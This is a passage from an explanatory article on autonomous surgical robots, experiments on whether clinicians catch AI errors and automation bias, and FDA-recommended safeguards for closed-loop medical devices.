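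The count is also a poor measure of how much autonomous surgery patients receive, because it gives a rarely used machine the same weight as da Vinci. The three robots at level 3, which all rank above AquaBeam, are TSolution One, which mills bone; ARTAS iX, which harvests hair follicles for transplants; and iSR'obot Mona Lisa 2.0, which positions needles for prostate biopsies.

### Stitching pig bowel with STAR

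Engineers first automated soft-tissue surgery by programming each stage in detail. The best-known example is the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), developed by a team that included Axel Krieger, now at Johns Hopkins University. STAR sews together two cut ends of bowel, a procedure called anastomosis. The stitches must be evenly spaced and tight, because bowel contents can leak through a gap and cause a serious infection.

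STAR's camera locates fluorescent markers on the tissue and measures its surface in 3D. A program works out where each stitch should go, and a *state machine*, a list of stages with rules for moving from one to the next, controls the sequence. According to Lu and colleagues, STAR sewed more consistently than human surgeons in a 2016 study of supervised operations on living animals. In a 2022 study, it did the same task in pigs through small incisions and could recover when the tissue was disturbed.

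Engineers can read a state machine and check what the robot will do in each stage, but they have to write rules for each new task. STAR also needs markers and a special camera. Krieger told Science Friday that older systems could automate "maybe one small task".

### Learning from demonstrations

SRT-H, the Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer, learned its movements from examples. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested it on part of a gallbladder removal, which involves a longer sequence of different actions than sewing bowel. The robot is a research version of the da Vinci, so its arms are much like those used in hospitals, but neural networks control their movements.

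The method is *imitation learning*. A person operates the robot many times while a computer records the camera images and the movements of the instruments. The network then receives the images from one moment in a recording and predicts the next movements. A training algorithm measures the error:

Error = average difference between the predicted movements and the person's movements

If the person moved the clip applier 2.0 millimetres to the left and the network predicts 1.4, the error is 0.6 millimetres. The algorithm then adjusts the network to reduce the error, as in the training of programs that colour tissue. Because the network learns from the person's movements, nobody has to write a rule for finding the duct.

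*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the recordings, which contain more than 18,000 demonstrations on 34 pig gallbladders. To get so many from so few organs, the team used clips that did not lock and stopped the scissors before they closed, so a person could repeat a step on the same tissue. Only the last repetition used a locking clip or cut the tissue.

The system learned from demonstrations by two research assistants who had no clinical roles and were trained by a surgical resident, although Krieger said on Science Friday that it learns by watching expert surgeons. Their demonstrations are probably good enough for learning to place a clip, but the network had no examples of how an experienced surgeon handles a difficult case.

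A well-known weakness of imitation is that a small error can put an instrument where no demonstrator ever put it, which is likely to make the network's next prediction worse. The chance of an error also grows with the number of steps in an operation. A robot that completes each step correctly 99% of the time finishes 17 steps without an error in about 84% of attempts. At 95% per step, that falls to 42%.

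The team therefore also recorded recoveries from mistakes. According to the project page, *SRT-H* (2025), the person demonstrating deliberately missed a grasp or misaligned an instrument, then showed how to correct it. This teaches the robot to fix the mistakes the team anticipated. Krieger said he became "a bit of a robot whisperer" because he had to guess how the robot would fail.

### One network for words, another for motion

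SRT-H divides the work between two networks. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* explains how they work together:

1. Every three seconds, the high-level network receives the five latest images from the main camera.
2. It produces an instruction for the next step, such as "place second clip on left tube". It also produces a correction, such as moving the right arm to the right, and a yes-or-no flag for whether the robot needs correcting.
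3. If the flag is yes, the low-level network receives the correction. If not, it receives the instruction for the next step.
4. The low-level network combines those words with images from the main camera and two small cameras on the instruments, and generates about two seconds of motion.

In one of the team's videos, the clip applier reaches around both tubes instead of one. The high-level network sends a correction, the low-level network moves the instrument, and the clip goes onto one tube.

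Using words makes the robot easier to supervise because a surgeon can read what it is about to do. The team also wants people to be able to correct it by speaking. But a clear instruction can still be wrong. In tests, the high-level network chose the right next step 97% of the time, the right flag 95% of the time and the right correction, out of 18 possible ones, 70% of the time. At one decision every three seconds, 95% accuracy means about five wrong flags in five minutes. Most are probably harmless because the network decides again three seconds later, but the robot can close a pair of scissors in that time.

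### Eight gallbladders

The team tested SRT-H on eight pig gallbladders not used in its training. The robot had to close off and cut two tubes, the cystic duct and the cystic artery. Hansen and colleagues divide this into 17 steps. In nine of them, the robot grasps the gallbladder once, places three clips on each tube and cuts each tube between the clips. In the other eight, it returns the instrument to its starting position after each clip or cut.

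SRT-H completed all 17 steps on all eight gallbladders, and nobody had to take over. It corrected itself about six times per operation, according to ZME Science. People still loaded the clips and swapped the clip applier for scissors, which a nurse would normally do.

The robot took about 41% longer than the one surgeon it was compared with, but it moved its instruments more smoothly and over a shorter distance. For this comparison, the team modified the instruments so that they did not actually clip or cut, which let the surgeon and the robot work on the same tissue. Krieger said the team deliberately ran the robot slowly so that someone could step in. A faster version might match the surgeon's time but would leave the supervisor less time to react.

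Eight successes out of eight is an impressive demonstration but weak evidence of safety. A robot that failed 31% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of completing eight operations in a row. Researchers would need about 1,000 operations without a major bile duct injury to show with similar confidence that a robot causes such injuries in no more than 0.3% of operations, roughly the rate for surgeons.

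At least in the demonstrations, people had also done the most dangerous part beforehand, separating the tissue until they had the critical view of safety. They excluded about 10% of the organs because the tubes crossed or branched. A robot that starts with two cleanly exposed tubes, which its instructions call "left" and "right", has little chance to make the surgeon's typical mistake of cutting the main bile duct instead.

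Some news reports made the test sound more realistic than it was. Musto wrote in *A robot might perform your next surgery* that the robot had operated on a "lifelike patient". Hansen and colleagues describe a setup in which the gallbladder and liver sat on a custom-made rack, a third robot arm held the tissue still, and a clamp kept the bile from leaking.

### Removing kidney tumours from gel models

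In September 2026, Krieger's group reported a robot that removes tumours from model kidneys. Kilmer and colleagues made the models from hydrogel, a soft, watery material, using CT scans of four patients. The aim was to remove each tumour with a 6-millimetre layer of healthy tissue around it, because cancer cells may remain if the cut enters the tumour.

Removing the tumour is difficult because it disappears from view as the robot cuts beneath it, and the surrounding tissue stretches. Before each cut, a camera measures the visible surface of the kidney. An *occupancy network* then estimates whether points throughout the kidney lie in the tumour, the layer around it or the rest of the organ. Kilmer and colleagues trained this network on simulated operations for each patient. A program plans the next cut from the resulting map, and a human supervisor checks the plan. One arm then lifts the tissue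 with a suction cup while the other cuts with an electric tool.

The researchers compared this robot with a version that made only one map at the start, and with a surgeon operating by hand.

| | Robot with a new map for each cut | Robot with one map | Surgeon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours removed without cutting into them | 8 of 8 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Average layer of healthy tissue | 6.4 mm | 3.8 mm | 4.3 mm |
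| Thinnest point of the layer, on average | 2.2 mm | Not measurable | 0.6 mm |
| Kidney tissue removed | 11.6 cm³ | 7.4 cm³ | 5.2 cm³ |
| Time | 12 min | 6.5 min | 3 min 46 s |

The robot that worked from a single map cut into three tumours, and the supervisor stopped the fourth operation when the cutting tool came too close to the suction cup. These results are good evidence that a fixed plan, which works for bone, can fail badly in tissue that stretches.

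The robot with new maps was not clearly better than the surgeon. It kept a safer distance from the tumour but removed more than twice as much tissue, and patients need healthy kidney tissue. The surgeon was also free to choose a thinner layer. A study cited by Kilmer and colleagues found that surgeons leave tumour at the edge in about 5.5% of real operations. At that rate, a surgeon would get eight clean results in a row 64% of the time.

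The robot also needed a lot of help. During 77 cuts, the supervisor rejected the plan and requested a new one 20 times, usually because stray points from the background had distorted the map. Eight of those requests came in one operation, and two operations needed none. The suction cup lost its grip three times, and someone reattached it by hand. When the researchers tested the network without the step that removes stray points, its average error in locating the tumour rose from 2.1 to 13.2 millimetres, more than twice the planned safety layer.

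Checking each plan before the cut makes sense for this operation. A surgeon can usually see a misplaced clip and may be able to replace it, but a cut into a tumour often goes unnoticed until a pathologist examines the tissue hours or days later. A supervisor who only watched the cutting would therefore have no reason to press stop. Under this arrangement, the human approves each plan (in the loop) and then supervises the cut with the ability to stop it (on the loop).

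### Learned cutting for knee replacements

Lu and colleagues developed ArthroCut, a learning-based system for cutting bone. It uses a general AI model for images and text, which they trained further on recordings of 21 knee replacements. The model receives the patient's scans, live video and the tracked positions of the bones and the robot, then writes short commands to move, align or cut. A filter blocks commands that make no sense at that moment, such as a cut before the saw is aligned.

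The knee replacement in this test required six flat cuts. In seven attempts on a model knee, ArthroCut made four of the cuts successfully every time, meaning the surface was within 1.5 millimetres of the plan on average. Each of the other two cuts succeeded in only four attempts. The average success rate of 86% overstates ArthroCut's performance, because an implant needs all six surfaces to fit, and only between one and four of the attempts had six good cuts. The researchers saw a small gap under the implant on the shin bone, where one of the two less reliable cuts was.

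ArthroCut easily outperformed the other learned systems in the test, several of which failed most of the cuts. But Lu and colleagues did not compare it with a commercial robot following a fixed plan, which is the more important comparison. Because bone keeps its shape, learning is less useful here than in soft tissue. It might help when the anatomy or the leg's position differs from the plan, but this experiment did not show that. ArthroCut also depends on its trackers, and Lu and colleagues warn that it is sensitive to markers drifting or disappearing from view.

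### What changes in a living patient

Bleeding is probably the biggest difference between excised tissue and a patient. Blood can hide a duct within seconds, and someone has to decide whether to press on the vessel, clear the blood away, place a clip or open the abdomen. SRT-H's team poured red dye over the tissue to simulate blood, and the robot still worked well. This shows that the network can cope with a change of colour, but not that the robot can stop a bleed, since none of the 17 steps it learned is meant to do that. The gel kidneys did not bleed either, and Kilmer and colleagues say their robot's program still needs a way to respond to bleeding.

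Breathing also moves the organs near the diaphragm, including the gallbladder and the kidneys. If a duct moves back and forth by 10 millimetres every five seconds, a movement planned from a one-second-old image could miss by almost 6 millimetres. A surgeon gets used to the rhythm and waits for the right moment. A robot could learn to do the same, but it would have to train on moving organs.

Tissue also looks different from one patient to the next. *SurgVIL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a network trained only on artificial models may work well on them but fail when the tissue or background changes. Real operations would provide better examples, but regulations and robot manufacturers often prevent researchers from recording the instruments' exact movements. Chen and colleagues instead estimated the movements from ordinary surgical videos. Their estimates were off by an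 average of 6.3 millimetres for a needle holder and 9.5 millimetres for scissors, far too much to guide a cut. Even so, adding the videos to precise recordings from artificial models made the robot more successful on real animal tissue.

Some robots already perform limited tasks in living animals, including suturing, freeing the cystic duct, retrieving gauze and injecting the retina, according to *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* (Gao, Chu and colleagues, 2026). Gao and colleagues' own system moved the camera by itself throughout complete kidney removals in live pigs, and kept the picture steadier than human assistants did. In recorded video, it correctly recognised 87 to 97% of the time spent in the three main stages of the operation but only 74% of pauses, partly because blood and smoke obscured the view. Gao and colleagues reasonably expect these errors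 to do little harm, since the surgeon is not cutting during a pause, but the same errors would matter much more in a robot that did the cutting itself.

In an emergency, the main safeguard is the surgeon, who Krieger says can always stop the robot and take over. But a surgeon who has been watching for half an hour would have to take over while the abdomen is filling with blood. Nordqvist notes a longer-term problem. Surgeons build confidence by repeating routine steps, which robots are likely to take over first, so trainees may get less practice at the skills they need when the machine fails.

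Researchers have paid little attention to built-in safety. Shahid and colleagues reviewed 220 studies, many of them on reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Fewer than 3% of the applied studies reported explicit safety constraints, mathematical proof of safe behaviour or tests designed around regulators' requirements. Simulation results also did not reliably predict real performance. In the seven studies that tested both, success rates on real equipment ranged from 10 percentage points higher than in simulation to 50 points lower.

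### Has a learned robot operated on a person?

Robots that follow a preset plan have cut human tissue by themselves for years, but robots that learned how to operate through training apparently had not done so by September 2026. Shahid and colleagues searched for studies published up to March 2026 and found no report of a robot using reinforcement learning to act autonomously inside a living person. In September, Nordqvist wrote that autonomous soft-tissue surgery was still confined to excised tissue and animals. An unpublished or more recent trial is possible, but the first such operation would probably attract a lot of attention.

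In July 2025, Krieger said his team would next test SRT-H on live pigs, with a first study in people to follow if the robot proved safe and effective. He expects hospitals to adopt smaller functions sooner, such as suction and holding tissue, and said the FDA had recently cleared a camera that follows the operation by itself. This order makes sense because a surgeon can correct a badly aimed camera or let go of tissue the robot has pulled the wrong way. Suction is somewhat riskier because it can damage delicate tissue, but it is much easier to stop in time than a cut.

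## Experiments on whether clinicians catch a machine's errors

A surgeon who can stop a machine protects the patient only if they notice its mistake in time. Clinicians can fail at this by accepting wrong advice, overlooking something because the machine did not mark it, or taking over too slowly when an automatic machine goes wrong. Researchers have mostly studied whether clinicians accept wrong advice, usually by inserting deliberate errors into an AI's output and counting how often clinicians follow them.

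### Accepting wrong advice

In the best-known experiment, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

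| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists never rated the images without suggestions, as Diagnostic Imaging notes, so their unaided accuracy is unknown. It probably lay between the figures in the columns. If correct suggestions improved accuracy, the gap between the columns overstates the harm from incorrect ones.

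A more recent study in Milan found a smaller effect. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. When the radiologists saw the AI's rating first, they followed a wrong one in 65 of 180 cases (36%). When they gave their own rating first, they changed a correct rating to the AI's wrong one in 61 of 180 (34%).

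Filippo Pesapane, who led the study, recommends reading the image before looking at the AI's output, and in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* calls this "the cheapest available protection". The two percentages measure slightly different things, but they suggest that reading the image first offers little protection.

Doctors also follow wrong advice from chatbots. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the errors affected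 only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, so the loss was probably larger among those who read the advice.

All 44 participants had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. The course did not fully protect them from the AI's errors, but it may have helped. The trial could not test this because it had no untrained group.

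Clinicians sometimes judge the evidence correctly and still follow wrong advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes an experiment in which trainee radiologists received misleading estimates of cancer risk. Their BI-RADS ratings did not get significantly worse, but their management decisions did. In 19.4% of the cases they had rated correctly, they changed the patient's management to match the AI's estimate.

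Clinicians' failure to catch a machine's errors may have little to do with the source being a machine. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labeled as coming from AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy regardless of the label.

### How experience and error rates change the result

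Experience usually helps clinicians resist a machine's errors. In Milan, the least experienced radiologists followed 42% of the wrong ratings they saw first, and the most experienced followed 30%. The difference was much larger in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, which tested nine readers on brain scans. Inexperienced readers called 63% of the scans with false AI findings unremarkable when they worked alone, but only 23% when they saw the findings. Very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable both times. But each group read only 30 such scans under each condition, so the study could have missed a modest effect on the experts.

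Even experts cannot catch an error if they don't know the right answer. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment with 228 physicians on difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Without advice, the physicians chose an optimal treatment in only 106 of 225 decisions (47%). The researchers had picked complex cases because their AI also did worse on them, so the AI most needs supervision in the cases where physicians are least able to provide it.

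All these experiments included far more AI errors than a good product would make. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial of a more accurate AI, which displayed a wrong prediction in 120 of 5,264 readings (2.3%). Only 12 readings, at most one in ten of those with an AI error, met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting the error. Overall, pathologists were much more likely to make a correct diagnosis with the AI. The result is reassuring, although a pathologist reading a slide usually has more time than a surgeon looking at a bleeding duct.

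Cardiologists also seem to be good at catching an AI's errors. In the trial reported in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations (invented details) in 6.5% of the AI's responses. They usually spotted the hallucinations, and they made fewer errors overall with the AI than without it. However, the 6.5% comes from the cardiologists' own reports, so it may not include hallucinations they missed.

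Time pressure probably makes people accept more errors, but the evidence is thin. The Milan researchers suspected that hurried readers fall back on shortcuts, but they did not test this. The Pakistani trial gave both groups the same 75 minutes, so it did not test the effect of time pressure either. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check. Urgency could have the same effect because it leaves less time for checking.

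### Explanations and displayed confidence

Showing clinicians why the AI reached its answer might help them catch its errors. When the Milan researchers added heatmaps showing which parts of the image had influenced the AI, the radiologists followed 18% of wrong ratings instead of 36%. But the heatmaps came in the last of three rounds on the same 200 mammograms. By then, the radiologists may have learned that the AI was unreliable, or remembered some of the images.

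Other studies found no such benefit. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, showing physicians the AI's reasoning did not reduce the effect of its misleading answers, though the estimate is extremely imprecise. In an experiment described in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when bad advice came with a convincing explanation.

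A warning about the particular case may work better than an explanation. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians trained in AI could consult ChatGPT on six cases, with deliberate errors in ChatGPT's answers to three of them. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and a score and traffic-light rating for its answer to each case. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

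The score was the average of ratings by three AI models from different families. The test favoured this method because the researchers had inserted the errors by hand, and there was no reason to expect the other models to share them. Models trained on similar material may make the same natural mistakes, and the traffic light would then be green for a wrong answer. The trial also cannot show whether the traffic light or the general accuracy figure made the difference.

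### When the machine misses something

When an AI misses a tumour or a polyp, nothing on the screen prompts a second look, whereas a wrong suggestion at least gives the clinician something to check. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested this on ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 mammograms, first without AI and then, at least six weeks later, with a commercial AI. Fourteen of the mammograms showed cancers that the AI missed.

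The readers detected a median of 71% of those cancers on their own and 39% with the AI, a difference of four or five cancers out of 14. They had seen the images before, which should have helped them if it had any effect.

Pesapane attributes the drop to readers looking less carefully. Cameras showed that their eyes settled on the images only slightly less often when the AI had missed the cancer (0.44 times a second, compared with 0.47). Such a small change seems unlikely to explain most of the missed cancers. More likely, the readers often saw the suspicious area and decided it was harmless because the AI had not marked it.

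The AI's false alarms unexpectedly improved the readers' decisions. On healthy mammograms that the AI had marked, readers correctly dismissed 39% with the AI and 21% without it. The AI's displayed confidence scores may explain this. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy mammogram that six of the ten readers marked as suspicious when working alone. Only two did so with the AI, which had marked three areas but scored them 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. A low score next to a mark can apparently reassure a worried reader, which helps when the patient is healthy but could be dangerous when the AI gives a real cancer a low score.

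According to AuntMinnie, the researchers want AI systems adjusted to miss fewer cancers without showing more marks, because extra marks slow readers down. Readers took a median of 34 seconds on images with four or more marks and 25 seconds on images with none. The two aims may conflict, since a system that also marks less suspicious areas to catch more cancers will usually show more marks.

Another remedy is for the AI to give no answer when it is unsure. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall but Increases False Negatives* (2025) found that this reduced harm overall but led to more missed cases. Clinicians may have taken the lack of an answer as reassurance. Operating-room displays that stop marking an image when confidence falls carry the same risk.

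### Taking over too slowly

Live procedures don't give clinicians the time to think that still images and written cases do, and there is much less evidence about live procedures. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* points out that nobody has run a comparable experiment in which ultrasound operators receive deliberately wrong suggestions during a live scan.

To take over from an automatic machine, a clinician has to notice the problem, work out what is wrong and regain control, which is harder than pressing a stop button. In *User Experience Evaluation of a Spinal Surgery Robot*, nurses used the emergency stop successfully every time, but they were following an instruction to use it, so the study did not measure whether they would have noticed the need for it on their own.

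Regaining control can take a long time without practice. *Assessment and application of non-technical skills in robotic-assisted surgery* describes a study by Zattoni and colleagues in which teams rehearsed an emergency switch from robotic to open surgery during prostate removal. Over 20 simulations, the time needed to switch fell by 55%. Slower switches involved more errors, often because people did not know the order of the steps. The robot in these rehearsals only copied the surgeon's movements, so the surgeon had been operating throughout. A surgeon who had been watching a robot work would probably need longer to understand the situation.

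Automation tends to help while it works but make failures harder to handle. In simulated ear surgery, a drill that stops automatically near nerves and other critical structures reduced injuries. It also left novices less aware of what was happening in the operation, so they might struggle if the automatic stop failed.

Experience does not necessarily make people step in sooner. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), people with different amounts of experience watched a non-medical robot and intervened when they thought it was failing. Novices relied on obvious signs, such as the robot getting stuck near a wall. People who knew the robot well gave it more time to solve problems by itself. Waiting is sensible when a delay does no harm, but not when a surgical robot is about to cut an artery.

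The robot could instead request help when it is uncertain. *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) argues that constant monitoring puts a heavy burden on supervisors, and tests a surgical robot that estimates its own uncertainty to decide when to hand over control. The surgeon would have less monitoring to do, but the robot would not hand over control if it made an error while its estimated uncertainty was low.

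### Rejecting correct advice

Clinicians also reject advice that would have helped. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) compared two versions of an AI model, one of which could use external tools and let physicians check its steps. Physicians judged about 314 outputs from each version. They distrusted a correct output 37 times with the ordinary version and 5 times with the tool-using version. They trusted a wrong output 67 times with the ordinary version and 49 times with the tool-using version, so being able to check the steps reduced wrongful rejection much more than wrongful trust.

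Some clinicians are more sceptical of machines than of colleagues. In breast screening, two people often read each mammogram. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* examined what happened when an AI replaced the first reader. The second reader's odds of correcting a wrong first reading were about twice as high when it came from the AI as when it came from a person. Second readers also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly flagged. Final accuracy was lower with the AI (80.8%) than with two people (85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms than a human first reader and the second readers' extra scepticism did not make up for them.

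A clinician using an accurate machine can also do worse than the machine alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. The median score was 76% for those with a chatbot and 74% for those without, not a significant difference. The chatbot alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Physicians who copied its answers would have scored about 90%, but they would not have caught any of its mistakes.

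Later trials found more benefit from physicians working with AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a trial by Goh and colleagues in which GPT-4 improved physicians' decisions about patient care, and one by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved diagnosis whether physicians saw its opinion before or after forming their own. Physicians with AI did not clearly beat the AI alone in either trial. *AI Consilium* also cites pooled evidence from Wang and colleagues showing that clinicians using language models do better on average than clinicians without them on several measures of diagnosis. The size of the benefit varies widely, and studies with disappointing results may have gone unpublished.

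AI generally helps clinicians, but it is much less clear that clinicians improve the AI's results. These trials used written cases, which leave out the examination of a real patient and so may favour the AI. Pesapane also cites a study from July 2026 in which AI brought general radiologists' cancer detection closer to that of breast specialists. Such an improvement would be valuable in a hospital with no specialist, even if the AI alone did equally well.

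### When supervision stops helping

Suppose a clinician working alone gets 150 of 1,000 decisions wrong, and a machine working alone gets 100 wrong. The clinician now supervises the machine. The *catch rate* is the share of the machine's errors that the clinician corrects in time. The *override rate* is the share of its correct decisions that the clinician wrongly overrules. If *m* is the machine's error rate, *c* the catch rate and *o* the override rate, then:

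Wrong decisions per 1,000 = 1,000 × [m × (1 − c) + (1 − m) × o]

| Who decides | Machine errors that get through | Correct decisions overruled | Total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | n/a | n/a | 150 |
| Machine alone | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Both: 60% caught, 2% overruled | 40 | 18 | 58 |
| Both: 60% caught, 5% overruled | 40 | 45 | 85 |
| Both: 60% caught, 10% overruled | 40 | 90 | 130 |
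| Both: 30% caught, 5% overruled | 70 | 45 | 115 |

These rates are invented, although a 60% catch rate is close to the Milan result without heatmaps. In the last two rows, the clinician and machine together do better than the clinician alone but worse than the machine alone, as did physicians using the chatbot in the 2024 trial.

A clinician can catch most of a machine's errors and still make as many wrong decisions as they would without it. For example, a machine might be wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, while a clinician who ignores it is wrong in 150. If their mistakes are unrelated, the clinician corrects 85 of the machine's 100 errors but also overrules 135 of its 900 correct decisions, which leaves 15 + 135 = 150 wrong decisions.

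Supervision beats the machine alone only if:

o < c × m ÷ (1 − m)

If a machine is wrong 10% of the time, supervision reduces errors only when the clinician is more than nine times as likely to overrule a wrong decision as a correct one. The table shows the highest override rate at which supervision still prevents as many errors as it causes.

| Machine errors per 1,000 decisions | Clinician catches 30% | Clinician catches 60% | Clinician catches 90% |
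|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 7.5% | 15% | 22.5% |
| 100 | 3.3% | 6.7% | 10% |
| 50 | 1.6% | 3.2% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.9% |

As a machine becomes more accurate, a clinician can wrongly overrule fewer of its correct decisions and still improve on its results. If the machine makes 10 errors in 1,000 decisions, a clinician who catches 60% of them corrects 6, and wrongly overruling 6 of the 990 correct decisions cancels that benefit.

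Slow takeovers reduce the catch rate, because an error the clinician notices too late still harms the patient. If half of the catches in the 60% and 5% example came too late, the number of wrong decisions would rise from 85 to 115, which is more than if the machine acted alone.

The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally bad. If an uncaught machine error does ten times as much harm as a wrongful override, the break-even override rate is ten times as high, or 67% instead of 6.7% in the same example. That ratio might be realistic for a robot that cuts tissue, because a needless pause usually lasts only a few seconds. But needlessly stopping a norepinephrine infusion can make a patient's blood pressure collapse, so a supervisor whose readiness to override makes the robot safer could make the drug pump more dangerous.

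## Limits, fallbacks and overrides built into automatic devices

An override protects the patient only if someone uses it in time, so engineers also build limits into the machine. In the United States, the main official advice on how to do this is the FDA's September 2023 guidance on closed-loop devices. It covers devices including automatic anaesthesia machines, ventilators, insulin pumps and machines that warm or cool the body.

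The FDA's website still lists the guidance as final, and there is no sign of a replacement. However, a new version of the regulation it cites on manufacturers' quality systems, based on the international standard ISO 13485, took effect on 2 February 2026. The FDA has added a cover note to the guidance telling manufacturers to check the new version. The guidance is not binding, so a manufacturer may take a different approach that satisfies the law.

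The FDA refers manufacturers to IEC 60601-1-10, the international standard for developing closed-loop controllers, for much of the technical detail. Engineers who follow it identify the disturbances that could disrupt the controller and specify how quickly and accurately the controller should respond and what it should do after a fault.

### Each safeguard and the failure it addresses

| Safeguard the FDA recommends | What could go wrong without it |
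|---|---|
| Conditions for starting automatic mode | The controller starts with too little information about the patient |
| Conditions for ending it | Staff take over without knowing the current dose or why automatic control ended |
| Upper and lower limits on the dose | A wrong reading or calculation leads to an extreme dose |
| A limit on the total dose | Many reasonable doses add up to an overdose, especially if some have not acted yet |
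| A limit on the rate of change | The controller overreacts, then cuts back too far |
| Sensor checks | The controller responds to noise, an old reading or a drifting sensor |
| Alarms | The machine reaches its limits and nobody notices |
| A fallback mode | A cable comes loose, and treatment stops or continues out of control |
| Logs | Investigators cannot work out what happened |
| Unobstructed takeover | A clinician has to struggle with the machine in an emergency |

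The starting conditions matter again when automatic control resumes. The FDA recommends that the device ask, before it restarts, about any extra drug a nurse gave by hand while the controller was off. Otherwise, the device would not count that drug toward its limit on the total dose.

Dose limits can be loose. *A comparison of propofol-to-BIS post-operative intensive care sedation* describes an automatic system that capped the calculated propofol concentration at 15 micrograms per millilitre. That is five times the concentration in the earlier propofol pump example, so the cap would stop only a gross error. A cap much closer to the usual dose would catch more errors but would also block the unusually large doses that some patients need.

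Limits on the rate of change give a drug time to act before the controller adds more. In *Clinical efficacy and safety of automatic remifentanil administration*, a trial during burn surgery, the controller had to wait 10 seconds after each change before making another. In their computer model, Sriram and colleagues limited how fast the blood pressure itself could change by giving the controller a series of intermediate targets, because lowering pressure too quickly after some strokes can damage the brain.

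A controller that reacts faster can perform worse. In *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems*, Felippe, Dias and colleagues (2026) review a system that treated low blood pressure during caesarean sections. Its developers added a feature that gave drugs faster when the pressure was falling. The typical deviation from the target pressure rose from 9.5% to 13.1%, probably because the feature responded to noise from the finger-cuff sensor.

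A sensor that is accurate enough for a bedside monitor may not be accurate enough for a closed loop. The FDA recommends that manufacturers check recalls and adverse event reports for any existing sensor they plan to use. The controller also needs a rule for missing readings. Felippe and colleagues consider reusing the last reading acceptable for a very short gap but dangerous for a longer one. They also recommend a regular signal between the controller and the pump, so each can detect when the other has stopped responding.

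Alarms should cover the treatment as well as the patient's condition. The FDA wants a device to warn staff if it has been giving the maximum dose for longer than expected without reaching its target. It also recommends displaying how much drug the patient has received, because a controller that keeps blood pressure steady can hide a bleed.

The FDA's advice on takeover is the most demanding. Manufacturers should consider how long users need to react, and if safety depends on users noticing a danger and stepping in, they should submit test results showing that this protects patients adequately. Judging by the experiments in the previous section, that would be hard to show for many devices. The FDA also suggests that training should let people experience complacency and automation failures in simulated emergencies.

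The guidance gives no specific recommendations for machine learning, but the FDA encourages manufacturers to discuss their plans with the agency, describe the model and its training, and explain how the patients in the data represent those the device will treat. Most of the safeguards in the table work equally well with a learned controller, because they limit the dose regardless of how the controller calculates it. A learned controller is harder to test, because engineers cannot easily predict how it will respond to readings unlike those in its training data.

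### No single stop button suits every device

Designers of automatic medical devices have to choose a safe state for each therapy, because stopping a treatment can be the most dangerous thing a device does, whereas cutting the power usually makes a factory robot safe.

| Treatment | What happens if it stops suddenly | A more suitable fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Propofol for a patient breathing unaided | The patient usually wakes | Stop the drug and call someone |
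| Norepinephrine for a patient in shock | Blood pressure can collapse within minutes, which can be fatal | Continue at a recent dose and call someone urgently |
| Ventilation of a patient who cannot breathe | The patient dies within minutes unless someone takes over | Continue with fixed settings and sound an alarm |
| Insulin for type 1 diabetes | Little at first, but ketoacidosis can develop within hours | Return to the patient's usual background rate |
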